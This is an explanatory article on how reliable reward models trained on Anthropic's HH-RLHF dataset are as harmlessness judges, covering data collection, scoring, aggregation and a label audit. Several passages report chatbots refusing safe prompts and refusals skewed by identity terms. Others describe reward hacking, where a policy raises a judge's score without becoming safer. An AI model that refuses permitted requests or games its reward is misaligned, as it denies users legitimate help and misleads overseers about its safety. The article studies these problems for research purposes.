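# Using a reward model trained on HH-RLHF to judge harmlessness: validity, agreement with human raters and reward hacking

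## What an HH-RLHF reward model is and how it came to judge harmlessness

HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback") is a public dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. Anthropic released it in 2022. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains a conversation with an AI assistant and two candidate responses, with the one a human worker preferred marked "chosen" and the other "rejected".

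A reward model is a language model trained on such pairs to score any response, with higher scores for the sort of response that people preferred. Some papers, including Anthropic's, call it a preference model. Anthropic built its reward models to train chatbots, but researchers soon began to use them to measure chatbots too. They send a chatbot a batch of harmful requests, score its responses with the reward model, and report the average score as the chatbot's harmlessness. Any automatic scorer used this way is a harmlessness judge.

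### From human choices to a score

People use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because good conduct is easier to recognise than to define. Most people can tell which of two replies to a question about poisons is worse, but few could write a rule that settles every such case. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who introduced the dataset in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected human feedback to help most where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise.

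People first compare pairs of responses, and engineers train a reward model to predict those comparisons. The language model they want to improve, called the policy, then writes responses to many prompts. The reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. No human needs to read anything in this last stage, which makes the method affordable. Bai and colleagues trained their policies on about 506,000 prompts, and a language model had written 369,000 of them.

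A reward model begins as an ordinary language model. Engineers add an output layer that produces a single number, r, for a response in the context of its conversation. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, give the usual training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. It carries the names of Bradley and Terry, who published a statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952. For one preference pair it is

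loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity inside the logarithm is the reward model's predicted probability that a person would prefer the chosen response. If both responses get the same score, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss jumps to 2.13. So training pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order.

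The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score the model produces would not change the loss, so a score of zero does not mark the border between safe and unsafe, and a score of 3.1 means nothing by itself. Bai and colleagues call their own models' scores "not directly meaningful".

The formula also contains nothing about harm. If the "chosen" and "rejected" labels were swapped, the same procedure would produce a model that prefers the worse response. The score can therefore reflect harmlessness only through the choices people made and the question Anthropic asked them.

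### How Anthropic collected the choices

Workers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant through a chat window. At each turn the assistant offered two responses, and the worker picked one, which then became part of the conversation. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred the response they picked. Anthropic discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

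Anthropic collected the comparisons through two separate tasks. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or for help with a piece of work, and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they did red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. Anthropic instructed them to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They might ask for help with a bank robbery or try to coax the assistant into being abusive, and they then picked the *more harmful* response.

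The harmless labels therefore reverse the worker's choice, so the response the worker clicked on becomes "rejected" and the other becomes "chosen". The chosen response can still be bad, because it only had to be less harmful than the other one. And because the conversation continued from the more harmful response, dialogues in the harmless part tend to get worse as they go. Anthropic used this design because it let attackers push a weakness as far as it would go, and because some workers got confused and made errors when early versions of the task asked them to provoke harm while picking the least harmful response. Bai and colleagues later regretted the design. They wrote that the data taught models what to avoid but gave little guidance on what a good answer to a harmful request looks like, and they advised others to have workers pick the less harmful response instead.

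Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as harmful, so the labels record each worker's own idea of harm. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a companion paper from the same company, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) call harm a complex and subjective concept and say they did not define it. Partway through the project, Anthropic sent its regular workers some suggestions, including that they might treat confident factual errors as harmful, which extends the concept well beyond crimes such as bank robbery.

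Language models with about 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) wrote nearly all the responses. Bai and colleagues divide the data by the kind of model that wrote each response.

| Phase | What wrote the responses | Helpful comparisons | Harmless comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An early assistant that had learned to imitate its own behaviour under a prompt full of well-behaved example dialogues | 44,000 | 42,000 |
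| Rejection sampling | The same assistant, usually writing 16 responses at a time, with a reward model picking the best | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A succession of RLHF-trained policies, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, about 95% of the harmless comparisons involve responses from one early assistant that had been through no RLHF, and none come from the online phase. The researchers kept collecting helpful comparisons as the models improved but stopped collecting harmless ones near the start. Someone who scores a 2026 chatbot with a reward model trained on the harmless part is therefore using it to rank text quite unlike its training data.

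Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where Anthropic invited only people in the United States who held the site's "Masters" qualification. Roughly 20 of them were producing about 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers read those workers' dialogues and made a list of "select" workers from the ones who wrote with sophistication and variety. They hired more through Upwork, a site for freelancers, after a similar light check. They did not filter anyone on label agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, but later found that their own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time.

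The select group had about 30 people. A second group, from Mechanical Turk, worked less regularly and got mainly red-teaming tasks, so the harmlessness data probably relies more than the helpfulness data on people Anthropic knew less well. Ganguli and colleagues count 324 workers in the whole red-teaming effort, about 50 of whom made roughly 80% of the attacks. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, about two thirds had at least a college degree, compared with about a third of the US population, and none reported being under 25. The dataset therefore reflects the preferences of a fairly small and fairly educated group of Americans in the early 2020s.

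### From training signal to measuring instrument

The two parts are separate, so anyone can train on either or both. A harmless-only reward model learns from the red-teaming comparisons alone, while a mixed one also learns from the helpful comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the company's "HH" chatbots as trained with both kinds of data.

In that work, Bai and colleagues used the score as a training signal. They fed it to the reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged, remarking that there was "no good reason" to use it in that exact form except that earlier work had done so. A training signal can be somewhat rough because it only has to move the policy in broadly the right direction, and if it goes wrong, people who talk to the finished chatbot have a chance to notice. When the score is used for evaluation, it is reported as the finding, so its errors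 enter the results without that later check.

The step from one use to the other took only months. Bai and colleagues had already tried their reward models on Bot Adversarial Dialogues, an outside collection of conversations in which each AI response is labeled harmful or not harmful. The harmful responses got significantly lower scores. This was encouraging because the text probably differed a good deal from the training data, but the test was an easy one. A reward model can separate clearly bad responses from the rest on average and still be useless for deciding which of two well-behaved chatbots is safer.

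Ganguli and colleagues then used the score as one of their main measures. They had workers attack four types of assistant, each at three sizes: a plain language model, one prompted to behave well, one with rejection sampling, and one trained with RLHF. For each attack, they scored every assistant response given the preceding conversation and used the lowest score to measure the worst response the attacker had elicited. They called the scorer a "harmlessness preference model", but they note in a footnote that it was also trained on helpfulness data, which makes it a mixed reward model. The attackers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, so the study has a human measure to compare with the automatic one.

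By both measures, rejection sampling made an assistant hard to attack, and the well-meaning prompt made little difference. The measures differed on the first finding in the paper's abstract, that RLHF models get harder to red-team as they grow. The reward model's scores show that trend clearly, but the attackers' own ratings show no clear trend with size for any type of assistant.

The assistants had also been optimised against the reward model that scored them. The RLHF assistants were trained to maximise its score, and the rejection-sampling assistants wrote 16 responses each time and showed the attacker the two it ranked least harmful. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge this and say they expected the RLHF models to do well on the measure by design. The trend may still be real, since noise in the attackers' self-ratings could hide a steady improvement. But when only the reward model detects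 an improvement, a reader can't tell whether the assistants became safer or just better at getting high scores from it. Ganguli and colleagues also thought the rejection-sampling assistants were harmless because they were evasive, so the score may have measured willingness to answer rather than harm.

The dataset is still widely used. According to Tanwar and Atanasova, by October 2026 it had over 28,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and data, and people had trained more than 501 publicly available reward models on it. That count includes models regardless of how they were later used.

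It is easy to find individual papers that use reward models as evaluators. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) trains a chatbot on an HH-RLHF task against reward models of 4 billion parameters. Because human raters can be costly, it evaluates the chatbot with larger reward models of 32 billion parameters, which it calls "golden rewards". Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a policy that accepts instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and define its performance on each objective as its expected reward for that objective. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) lists mean reward among its evaluation metrics for responses to HH-RLHF prompts, though its judges are general-purpose reward models from the Skywork family. The practice therefore extends beyond judges trained on HH-RLHF, and a paper that mentions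 the dataset may have used only its prompts.

Research on attacking chatbots usually relies on tools other than reward models. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 51% used classifiers, 46% asked a general language model to act as judge, 18% searched responses for refusal phrases and 17% used human annotation, often in combination. The review has no separate category for reward models. Many of the papers were still vague about what counts as harm. Only five developed their own definition, 23 gave none, and 18 left it to the evaluator.

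That vagueness can make results depend on the choice of judge. Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 responses, half from each of two chatbots, to eight automatic judges. The judges labelled between 1.9% and 7.7% of a chatbot's responses as harmful. One of the researchers labelled the responses by hand and found that 4.2% were harmful for one chatbot and 5.0% for the other. The judges also disagreed about which chatbot was more vulnerable. None of the eight was a reward model, but there is no obvious reason why a reward model would not have the same problem.

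Anyone who wants to use an HH-RLHF reward model as a judge, or to rely on a result based on one, must establish three things. First, the score has to measure harmlessness, even though the workers had no common definition of it and Bai and colleagues suspected that a bare "I can't answer that" was enough to score very well on red-teaming prompts. Second, the score has to agree with people's judgments, including those of people unlike the small group who supplied most of the labels. Third, that agreement has to hold after someone has optimised a chatbot against the reward model. Bai and colleagues warned from the start that wherever the reward model is wrong, training can exploit the error to raise the score without improving the chatbot's behaviour in the eyes of a human evaluator.

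## Choosing a model and turning its scores into a result

Anyone testing a reward model as a harmlessness judge first has to choose the model and decide how to combine hundreds of scores into one figure. Papers often describe both choices in a sentence or an appendix, yet either can change which chatbot is rated safer.

### The available judges

The most direct choice is a harmless-only reward model. Several papers use gpt2-large-harmless-reward_model, which a developer called Ray2333 shares on Hugging Face. It is built on GPT-2 large, which OpenAI released in 2019, and takes little compute to run because it has only about 774 million parameters. Its Hugging Face page, *gpt2 large harmless reward model*, lists its purpose as detecting harmful responses or RLHF. All its training labels are based on the same question about harm, but the conversations it was trained on are all from red-teaming.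 Harmless-only models also tend to prefer a refusal even when the request is safe, as Tanwar and Atanasova found with their own.

*ParetoHqD* (2025) trains a chatbot to be harmless, helpful and humorous. It measures harmlessness by the average score from Ray2333's model and uses a separate model to score each of the other two goals. The helpfulness model, *gpt2 large helpful reward model* on Hugging Face, is also by Ray2333. Rewards-in-Context, a 2024 project on training chatbots for several goals at once, had already used it.

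Some papers, including *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, call their judge "golden". In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) trained GPT-2 to imitate GPT-4's replies to HH-RLHF's red-teaming prompts, and used Ray2333's harmless model as the "golden reward model" to measure the result. They chose it because it did well on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Calling a model "golden" means that the experiment treats its scores as the truth, which isn't evidence that anyone checked them against people's judgments.

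A mixed reward model suits someone who wants to know which response people would prefer overall. It is harder to interpret as a harmlessness judge, because a response can score high by being useful. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models, a third of them mixed, and found that the mixed models gave scores closer to zero than the single-objective ones did, even on pairs they ranked correctly. A one-point gap may therefore indicate a clearer difference when it comes from a mixed model than from a harmless-only model.

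Reward models trained on HH-RLHF also vary widely in quality. Hugging Face's *HH-RLHF Reward Model* describes a half-billion-parameter model, trained on 25,000 of the dataset's pairs, that ranks held-out pairs only slightly better than chance. Its developer reports this and warns against relying on the model alone, but readers would not learn of its poor accuracy from a paper that mentioned only "a reward model trained on HH-RLHF."

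Other judges were trained on HH-RLHF along with several other datasets. The usual example is reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2 from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. It has 435 million parameters, according to the Hugging Face page for a smaller competitor, *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*. Broader training should help it with ordinary requests, which are absent from a red-teaming model's training data, but its score measures general quality. The version also matters, because the page for the earlier one, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large*, does not include HH-RLHF among the three training datasets it lists.

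In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) used the v2 model to measure both harmlessness and helpfulness. Pant scored 50 responses to violent-sounding prompts from the harmless part of HH-RLHF and counted any score of −3 or more as harmless. For 50 prompts from the helpful part, Pant counted any score above −2 as helpful. But a single score cannot separate harmlessness from helpfulness. A low score on a violent-sounding prompt might mean that the response was dangerous or only that it was gibberish, which is a real possibility with the 350-million-parameter chatbot Pant tested.

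*Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) uses an OpenAssistant reward model for two purposes. In one figure, its scores represent the "harmlessness" of HH-RLHF responses, while in the main results it supplies a "general" reward and another model measures harm. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) lists "deberta", "reward" and "cost" among its training objectives, and the first seems to be named after the model that scores it.

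A regressor learns from individual ratings instead of pairs. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained DeBERTa, a compact language model suited to classifying text, to read Anthropic's red-teaming transcripts and predict the attackers' 0-to-4 ratings. Unlike a pairwise score, its output is on the same scale as the ratings, and a higher score means more harm. Training minimised the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings, so a prediction of 2.5 estimates the average rating that attackers would give to similar conversations.

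Bianchi and colleagues used a harmfulness regressor to show that adding a few hundred safety examples to a chatbot's training data made its answers to malicious instructions less harmful. OpenAI's content moderation tool and the researchers' own reading of the responses agreed. But the regressor also rated good answers to everyday instructions as harmful, which the researchers attributed to its training data containing only red teaming examples. They trained a second version after adding 2,000 ordinary helpful examples with a rating of 0. It gave the everyday answers low scores, and the safety results still held. A regressor corrected this way is the better choice for scoring a mixture of harmful and innocent prompts.

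The last option is a cost model, which scores harm and leaves helpfulness to a separate reward model. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced it together with PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University. Their annotators first marked each response safe or unsafe, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. The cost model learns from the harmlessness ranking and the safety labels together. For each pair, its loss is

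loss = −log σ( C(worse) − C(better) ) − log σ( s(worse) × C(worse) ) − log σ( s(better) × C(better) )

where C is the cost, "worse" is the more harmful response, and s is +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the ordinary pairwise loss, except that the more harmful response should now score higher. The other two terms fix the zero point. They grow when an unsafe response has a cost below zero or a safe one has a cost above it, so training pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues justify this by imagining a borderline response with a cost of exactly zero and treating every safety label as a comparison with it.

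The zero point seems about right, at least for the initial chatbot. The cost scores of its responses were split almost evenly between positive and negative, and human annotators judged 53% of its responses harmful.

Other researchers have also used the cost model as a judge. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses a seven-billion-parameter version and reverses the sign, so a higher score means less harm. Duan and colleagues keep the sign and report average harmfulness. One limitation of the cost model is that it was trained on single questions and answers, not longer conversations. It also was not trained on HH-RLHF's preference pairs, so evidence that it works is of little use in assessing judges that were.

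| Judge | Built on | Learned from | A higher score means | Used as a judge by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless-only (Ray2333) | GPT-2 large, 774 million parameters | Harmless part of HH-RLHF | Less harmful than the alternative | Sun and van der Schaar; *ParetoHqD* |
| Mixed | Varies | Both parts of HH-RLHF | Preferred overall | Ganguli and colleagues |
| OpenAssistant v2 | DeBERTa, 435 million parameters | Several datasets, including HH-RLHF | Preferred overall | Pant |
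| Harm regressor | DeBERTa | Ratings of red-teaming conversations | More harmful | Bianchi and colleagues |
| Cost model | 7 billion parameters | PKU-SafeRLHF | More harmful; above zero, unsafe | Dai and colleagues; Duan and colleagues |

A harmless-only model is the natural choice for comparing two chatbots on the same red-teaming prompts. The cost model is much better suited to reporting a percentage of unsafe responses to single questions, because its zero point is based on human safety labels. The two general-preference judges are hard to recommend as the only measure of harmlessness.

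All of these models are small by current standards, so it takes little compute to run two that were trained on different data and check whether they agree. They may disagree, as they did when Duan and colleagues compared a dozen ways of training the same chatbot. The cost model rated Self-Align SFT as less harmful than DPO-Ori (−1.44 against −1.02, where lower is better), but the OpenAssistant judge rated DPO-Ori above Self-Align SFT (−1.97 against −2.18, where higher is better).

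### What a score means

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, and the amount can even differ from prompt to prompt. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and let f(x) be any quantity that depends on the prompt alone. Replace every score with r(x, y) + f(x). Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so the difference becomes

[ r(x, chosen) + f(x) ] − [ r(x, rejected) + f(x) ] = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

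and the loss stays exactly the same. A reward model could add 5 points to every response about poisons and take 3 from every response about insults, and no preference pair in the training data would count against it. If a response about poisons scores 2 and a response about insults scores −1, nobody can conclude that the second is more harmful. The shifts in a real model are probably not arbitrary, since one network scores every prompt, but nothing in the training makes them right.

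That is a serious problem for thresholds, because a rule such as "below −3 is harmful" assumes that −3 means the same thing on every prompt. Pant chose the cut-offs by checking where harmful responses fell in a range of scored examples. This is better than guessing, but it ties the cut-offs to that judge and that kind of prompt. The results were also sensitive to the choice of cut-off. The untrained chatbot's average score on the violent prompts was −3.60, not far from the cut-off, and the reported harmlessness rates ranged from 36% to 48% across four versions of the chatbot, a difference of six responses out of 50. The cost model's zero is better justified, because adding f(x) to its scores would change the second and third terms of its loss, though not the first.

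Comparing two chatbots' average scores on the same prompts is safer than using a threshold in one respect, because f(x) enters both averages equally and cancels in the difference. It doesn't cancel if the chatbots answered different prompts, or if one chatbot's average on drug questions is compared with its average on hate speech. It also remains in an average reported alone, which is therefore as uninformative as a single score.

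The difference in score between two responses to the same prompt gives a predicted probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred. For a gap of Δ points, the σ function from the training loss gives this probability as 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). The gap also converts to Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Setting e^Δ equal to 10^(Elo/400) gives about 174 Elo points for each point of score.

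| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring response | Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 87 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 347 |
| 4 | 98% | 695 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1,390 |

A modest-looking score gap can accompany a very large change in behaviour. Dai and colleagues had people compare responses from their original chatbot with those from a version that had been through three rounds of safety training. The human-judged harmlessness rating rose by 238 Elo points, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4 and means the later version would be preferred 80% of the time. Over the same training, the share of responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53% to 2.45%.

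These percentages predict the choices of people like those who labelled the training data, but only if the judge's confidence matches its accuracy, which an evaluator has to check. They compare the harmfulness of two responses, and both could be harmful, or neither. The formula does not apply to the regressor, whose scores are predicted ratings. With a cost model, the formula gives the probability that people would call the higher-scoring response the *more* harmful of the two.

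### Three summaries of the same ten prompts

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, answer the same ten harmful prompts. B scores 0.5 lower than A on each of the first nine prompts and 8 higher on the tenth. The table gives example scores.

| | Score on each of prompts 1–9 | Score on prompt 10 | Mean score | Prompts won | Share scoring at least 0 | Share scoring at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
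| A | 1.0 | −6.0 | 0.30 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.65 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

The same judge, scoring the same responses, ranks chatbots A and B differently depending on how its scores are summarised. B is safer by 0.35 points on mean score. A is safer by a wide margin on win rate, the share of prompts on which a chatbot gets the higher score. The thresholded rate, the share of responses that clear a fixed score, favours B if the threshold is 0 and A if it is 0.75.

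The conversion from score gap to preference applies to individual pairs, so it has to be done for each prompt before averaging. B's predicted preference is 38% on each of the first nine prompts and almost 100% on the tenth, which averages 44% and puts A slightly ahead. Converting the mean gap of 0.35 instead would give B 59% and wrongly make it the favourite.

Whether the mean or the win rate deserves more trust depends on the tenth prompt. If A gave working instructions for a bomb, that failure may well outweigh nine slightly brusquer refusals, and the win rate hides it. If A's response only contained odd formatting that was absent from the judge's training data, the mean reflects a quirk of the judge. The training data offer little help in telling these cases apart, because the loss barely distinguishes very large gaps. A correctly ranked pair adds about 0.002 to the loss at a gap of 6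 and 0.0003 at a gap of 8. The training data therefore constrain the exact size of the largest gaps least, even though those gaps move the mean most.

It is best to report the mean gap and the win rate together, and to read the responses behind the biggest gaps. Sun and van der Schaar report both measures, and the two mostly move together in their results. They had a chatbot write several responses to each prompt and kept the one that a second reward model scored highest. With the reward model they recommend, going from 30 responses to 50 raised the average golden score from 2.27 to 2.33, while the win rate against a fixed baseline fell from 82% to 81%. Both changes are small enough to be noise, but reporting only one measure could have suggested either an improvement or a decline, depending on which one was chosen.

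A thresholded rate needs more validation than the other two. Someone has to label a sample of responses by hand, choose the cut-off on part of the sample and test it on the rest. The regressor and the cost model need this check too, although their scores are better suited to a cut-off.

### Settings that change the score

A reward model reads its input as one stretch of text, which should follow the layout used in training. In HH-RLHF, each turn begins with a blank line and the label "Human" or "Assistant" followed by a colon. The Hugging Face page for Ray2333's harmless model includes an instruction to use this layout. Modern chatbots mark their turns in other ways, so an evaluator has to convert the conversation before scoring it. The instructions that come with a model are not always reliable. The sample code for the half-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face labels the person "User",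 although its training dataset uses "Human". An evaluator can score a few dozen pairs with known preferences in both layouts and see which layout ranks more of them correctly.

Text that exceeds the model's limit causes a worse problem. The limit is measured in tokens, which are word fragments, and 100 tokens make about 75 English words. GPT-2 large can take 1,024 tokens, and the half-billion-parameter model can take 256. The sample code for both cuts off any excess, and the usual default is to cut from the end, which is where the response is if it forms a single string with the conversation. Two different responses to the same long conversation can then become identical text and get identical scores. An evaluator should count the inputs that exceed the limit and, if there are any, drop the oldest turns first.

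Response length matters even when everything fits. Sun and van der Schaar capped responses to the red-teaming prompts at 48 tokens, the average length in their demonstration data. Pant allowed 50 and *ParetoHqD* 128. A short refusal fits into 48 tokens, or about 36 words, but a response that opens with a warning and then explains how to pick a lock might be cut off before the explanation, so the judge would score only the warning. Results at one cap are weak evidence for results at another, and a 2026 chatbot that writes several hundred words per answer far exceeds all three caps. The safest course is to let responses finish, report their average length, and repeat the comparison at a common cap to see whether the ranking holds.

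The method used to generate the chatbot's responses also affects the result. Dai and colleagues always used the most likely next token, which makes results repeatable but shows only one response per prompt. Duan and colleagues sampled with some randomness, as most deployed chatbots do. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer one time in 20 when sampled may give none under the first method, so a claim about rare failures needs several sampled responses to each prompt.

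Rounding also has a small effect. The sample code for Ray2333's model loads it in bfloat16, a compact number format in which values between 2 and 4 are spaced about 0.016 apart. Responses with close scores can therefore tie exactly, so a reported win rate should come with an explanation of how ties were counted.

A pairwise model learned to judge the last response given the conversation before it, so the equivalent for a longer conversation is to score each assistant turn separately, with the preceding turns as its prompt. Taking the lowest of those scores, as Ganguli and colleagues did, is a sensible way to look for the worst moment. However, f(x) changes at every turn because the preceding conversation does, so the lowest score may not belong to the most harmful response.

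The regressor was trained on ratings of whole conversations, so it is best suited to full red-teaming transcripts, although Bianchi and colleagues applied it to single answers. The cost model was trained only on single question-answer pairs. It will still score a ten-turn dialogue, but its zero point may no longer separate safe from unsafe.

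## What the training labels record

Careful formatting and averaging can't make a reward model a better guide to harm than the labels it was trained on. The labels in the harmless part of HH-RLHF record only which of two responses the rater preferred, not how good the preferred response is.

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) developed a set of categories using 400 conversations. They then took a random tenth of the harmless part of HH-RLHF, about 4,200 conversations, and sorted each preferred response by hand.

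| Category | Share of preferred responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% | Calls an insulting question about old people a little unfair and offers to talk it over |
| Unhelpful: fails to answer, by writing nonsense, repeating the question or not understanding it | 44.5% | Meets a request for perverse words with an unfilled placeholder |
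| Harmful: does what the attacker wanted, or voices a harmful opinion about a minority | 43.7% | Offers to help with illegal hiring and recommends places to buy a slave |

Fewer than one in eight preferred responses were answers a developer would want a chatbot to copy. Workers chose the harmful ones only because the alternative was worse. In one conversation, a worker posing as a detective wants to frame somebody for a murder and suggests a homeless man who is already in jail. The preferred response asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to choose from, while the rejected one proposes also accusing the man of an earlier killing.

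The percentages are more reliable than the individual judgments behind them. The researchers labelled most conversations only once. When they labelled 400 a second time, the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), or roughly 70% raw agreement. For example, two annotators disagreed about whether a lukewarm comment about Black Lives Matter was harmful or acceptable. But the totals were close, with 162 harmful responses in one count and 170 in the other. A bigger weakness is that the scheme has no obvious category for a normal answer to an innocent question, and the harmless part contains some innocent questions.

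### Trivial prompts, serious crimes and the names of groups

Workers had no definition of harm to follow, so they wrote very different prompts. Chehbouni and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the red-teaming prompts into ten topics. Most were predictable, such as theft, drugs, violence, privacy and racist language. They named one cluster "irrelevant" because its prompts would not lead a chatbot to produce anything harmful. It includes a question about what noises dinosaurs made, but also an ethnic joke about Joe Biden. Elsewhere in the data, one worker asked what the assistant would write in alphabet soup, and another asked how to drug someone at a bar.

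The dataset has no severity labels for giving serious pairs more weight. A worker who asked about alphabet soup still had to mark one response as "more harmful". The worker probably made that choice for some reason other than harm, but the reward model learns from it as a judgment of harm.

The two parts of the dataset also mention some groups of people at different rates. Chehbouni and colleagues searched the prompts for 50 identity terms. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, while "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpful part. A model trained on both parts could learn to associate some groups' names with danger, even if no worker intended that.

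### What chatbots learned from the labels

The same researchers tested this by training chatbots on the pairs. They started from GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, older models without extensive safety training, so they could attribute any caution to the dataset. They trained each model separately on the helpful part alone, on the full dataset, and on a filtered version that left out every prompt containing one of the 50 identity terms. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model and instead applies a similar pairwise loss to the chatbot's own probabilities.

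They then gave each chatbot 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a test for over-refusal. They sampled 25 responses to each prompt and searched them for phrases that suggest a refusal, such as "I'm sorry".

| Base model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
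| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

After training on the full dataset, all three chatbots refused unsafe prompts roughly two to three times as often as safe ones, so the labels carry information about harm. But the chatbots still refused between 16% and 34% of the safe prompts.

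Many of these refusals look more like confusion than caution. When the researchers asked the Pythia chatbot how to terminate a contract, it replied that it didn't understand the question. The GPT-2 chatbot trained on the full dataset used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% for the version trained on the helpful part. Chehbouni and colleagues suspect that the chatbots learned to respond this way from the many preferred responses that fail to answer. Training on the full dataset did make all three chatbots less likely to write toxic text, but a chatbot can also avoid toxic text by failing to answer.

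The researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe XSTest prompts about absurd forms of discrimination. The GPT-2 chatbot trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the time when the term was "African American" and 88% when it was "Hispanic", but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". The rest of the wording stayed the same, so the group's name must account for the differences.

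Filtering removed only about 4% of the training pairs, yet it cut GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts by about a third. The effect was smaller for OPT and absent for Pythia. All three filtered chatbots also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so part of the change may be that they became less cautious in general.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about judges, because the researchers trained chatbots, not reward models. The chatbots were also first trained to imitate the preferred responses, which may have caused some of their evasiveness. A reward model skips that step, but it learns from the same comparisons and may well pick up the same associations.

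Users of the dataset tend to treat such side effects as unavoidable. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the dataset's original paper and found that half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as a consequence of making models safe. They think poor data and oversimplified objectives partly cause the trade-off.

### When a relative label is enough

The audit's 43.7% isn't an error rate, because Anthropic asked for comparisons, and a reward model needs only comparisons to learn a ranking. The label on the detective's conversation is arguably correct, since inventing a second murder is worse than asking a callous question. From many such pairs, a model can learn degrees of harm that a safe-or-unsafe label would miss.

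HH-RLHF isn't unusual in having harmful responses among its preferred ones. In BeaverTails, a related dataset from the researchers behind PKU-SafeRLHF, 45% of the preferred responses are harmful. But BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF include a safety label for every response, so users can tell which pairs contain two harmful responses, whereas users of HH-RLHF have to read the pairs to find out.

The reward model's score can be used to rank responses like the ones that workers compared, but a high score doesn't show that a response is harmless. A chatbot could raise its score on every prompt by replacing appalling answers with merely bad ones, and the model would be right to rank each new answer above the old one.

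Agreement with workers' labels does not show that a reward model measures harm if some other property produces nearly the same ranking. Suppose a reward model follows a crude rule that scores a response higher the less it engages with the request. It would rank both an incomprehensible reply and a flat refusal above instructions for a robbery, as a worker would. Only a pair in which the worker preferred a thoughtful explanation to an empty reply would count against the rule.

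The audit limits how common those pairs can be, because only 11.8% of preferred responses were acceptable, and that figure includes flat refusals as well as explanations. Many of these acceptable responses were presumably preferred to a harmful alternative, and the crude rule also ranks those pairs correctly. A reward model can therefore fit a large share of the labels by rewarding empty replies, and very few pairs would penalise it for doing so. This may do little damage to the ranking on red-teaming prompts, but it would make the ranking wrong on ordinary requests, where an empty reply is a bad one.

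### Why good answers to harmful requests are rare

Bai and colleagues imagined an assistant that would do better than flatly refuse a harmful request. Like a "hostage negotiator", it would explain why the request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. But their collection method kept most of that behaviour out of the data.

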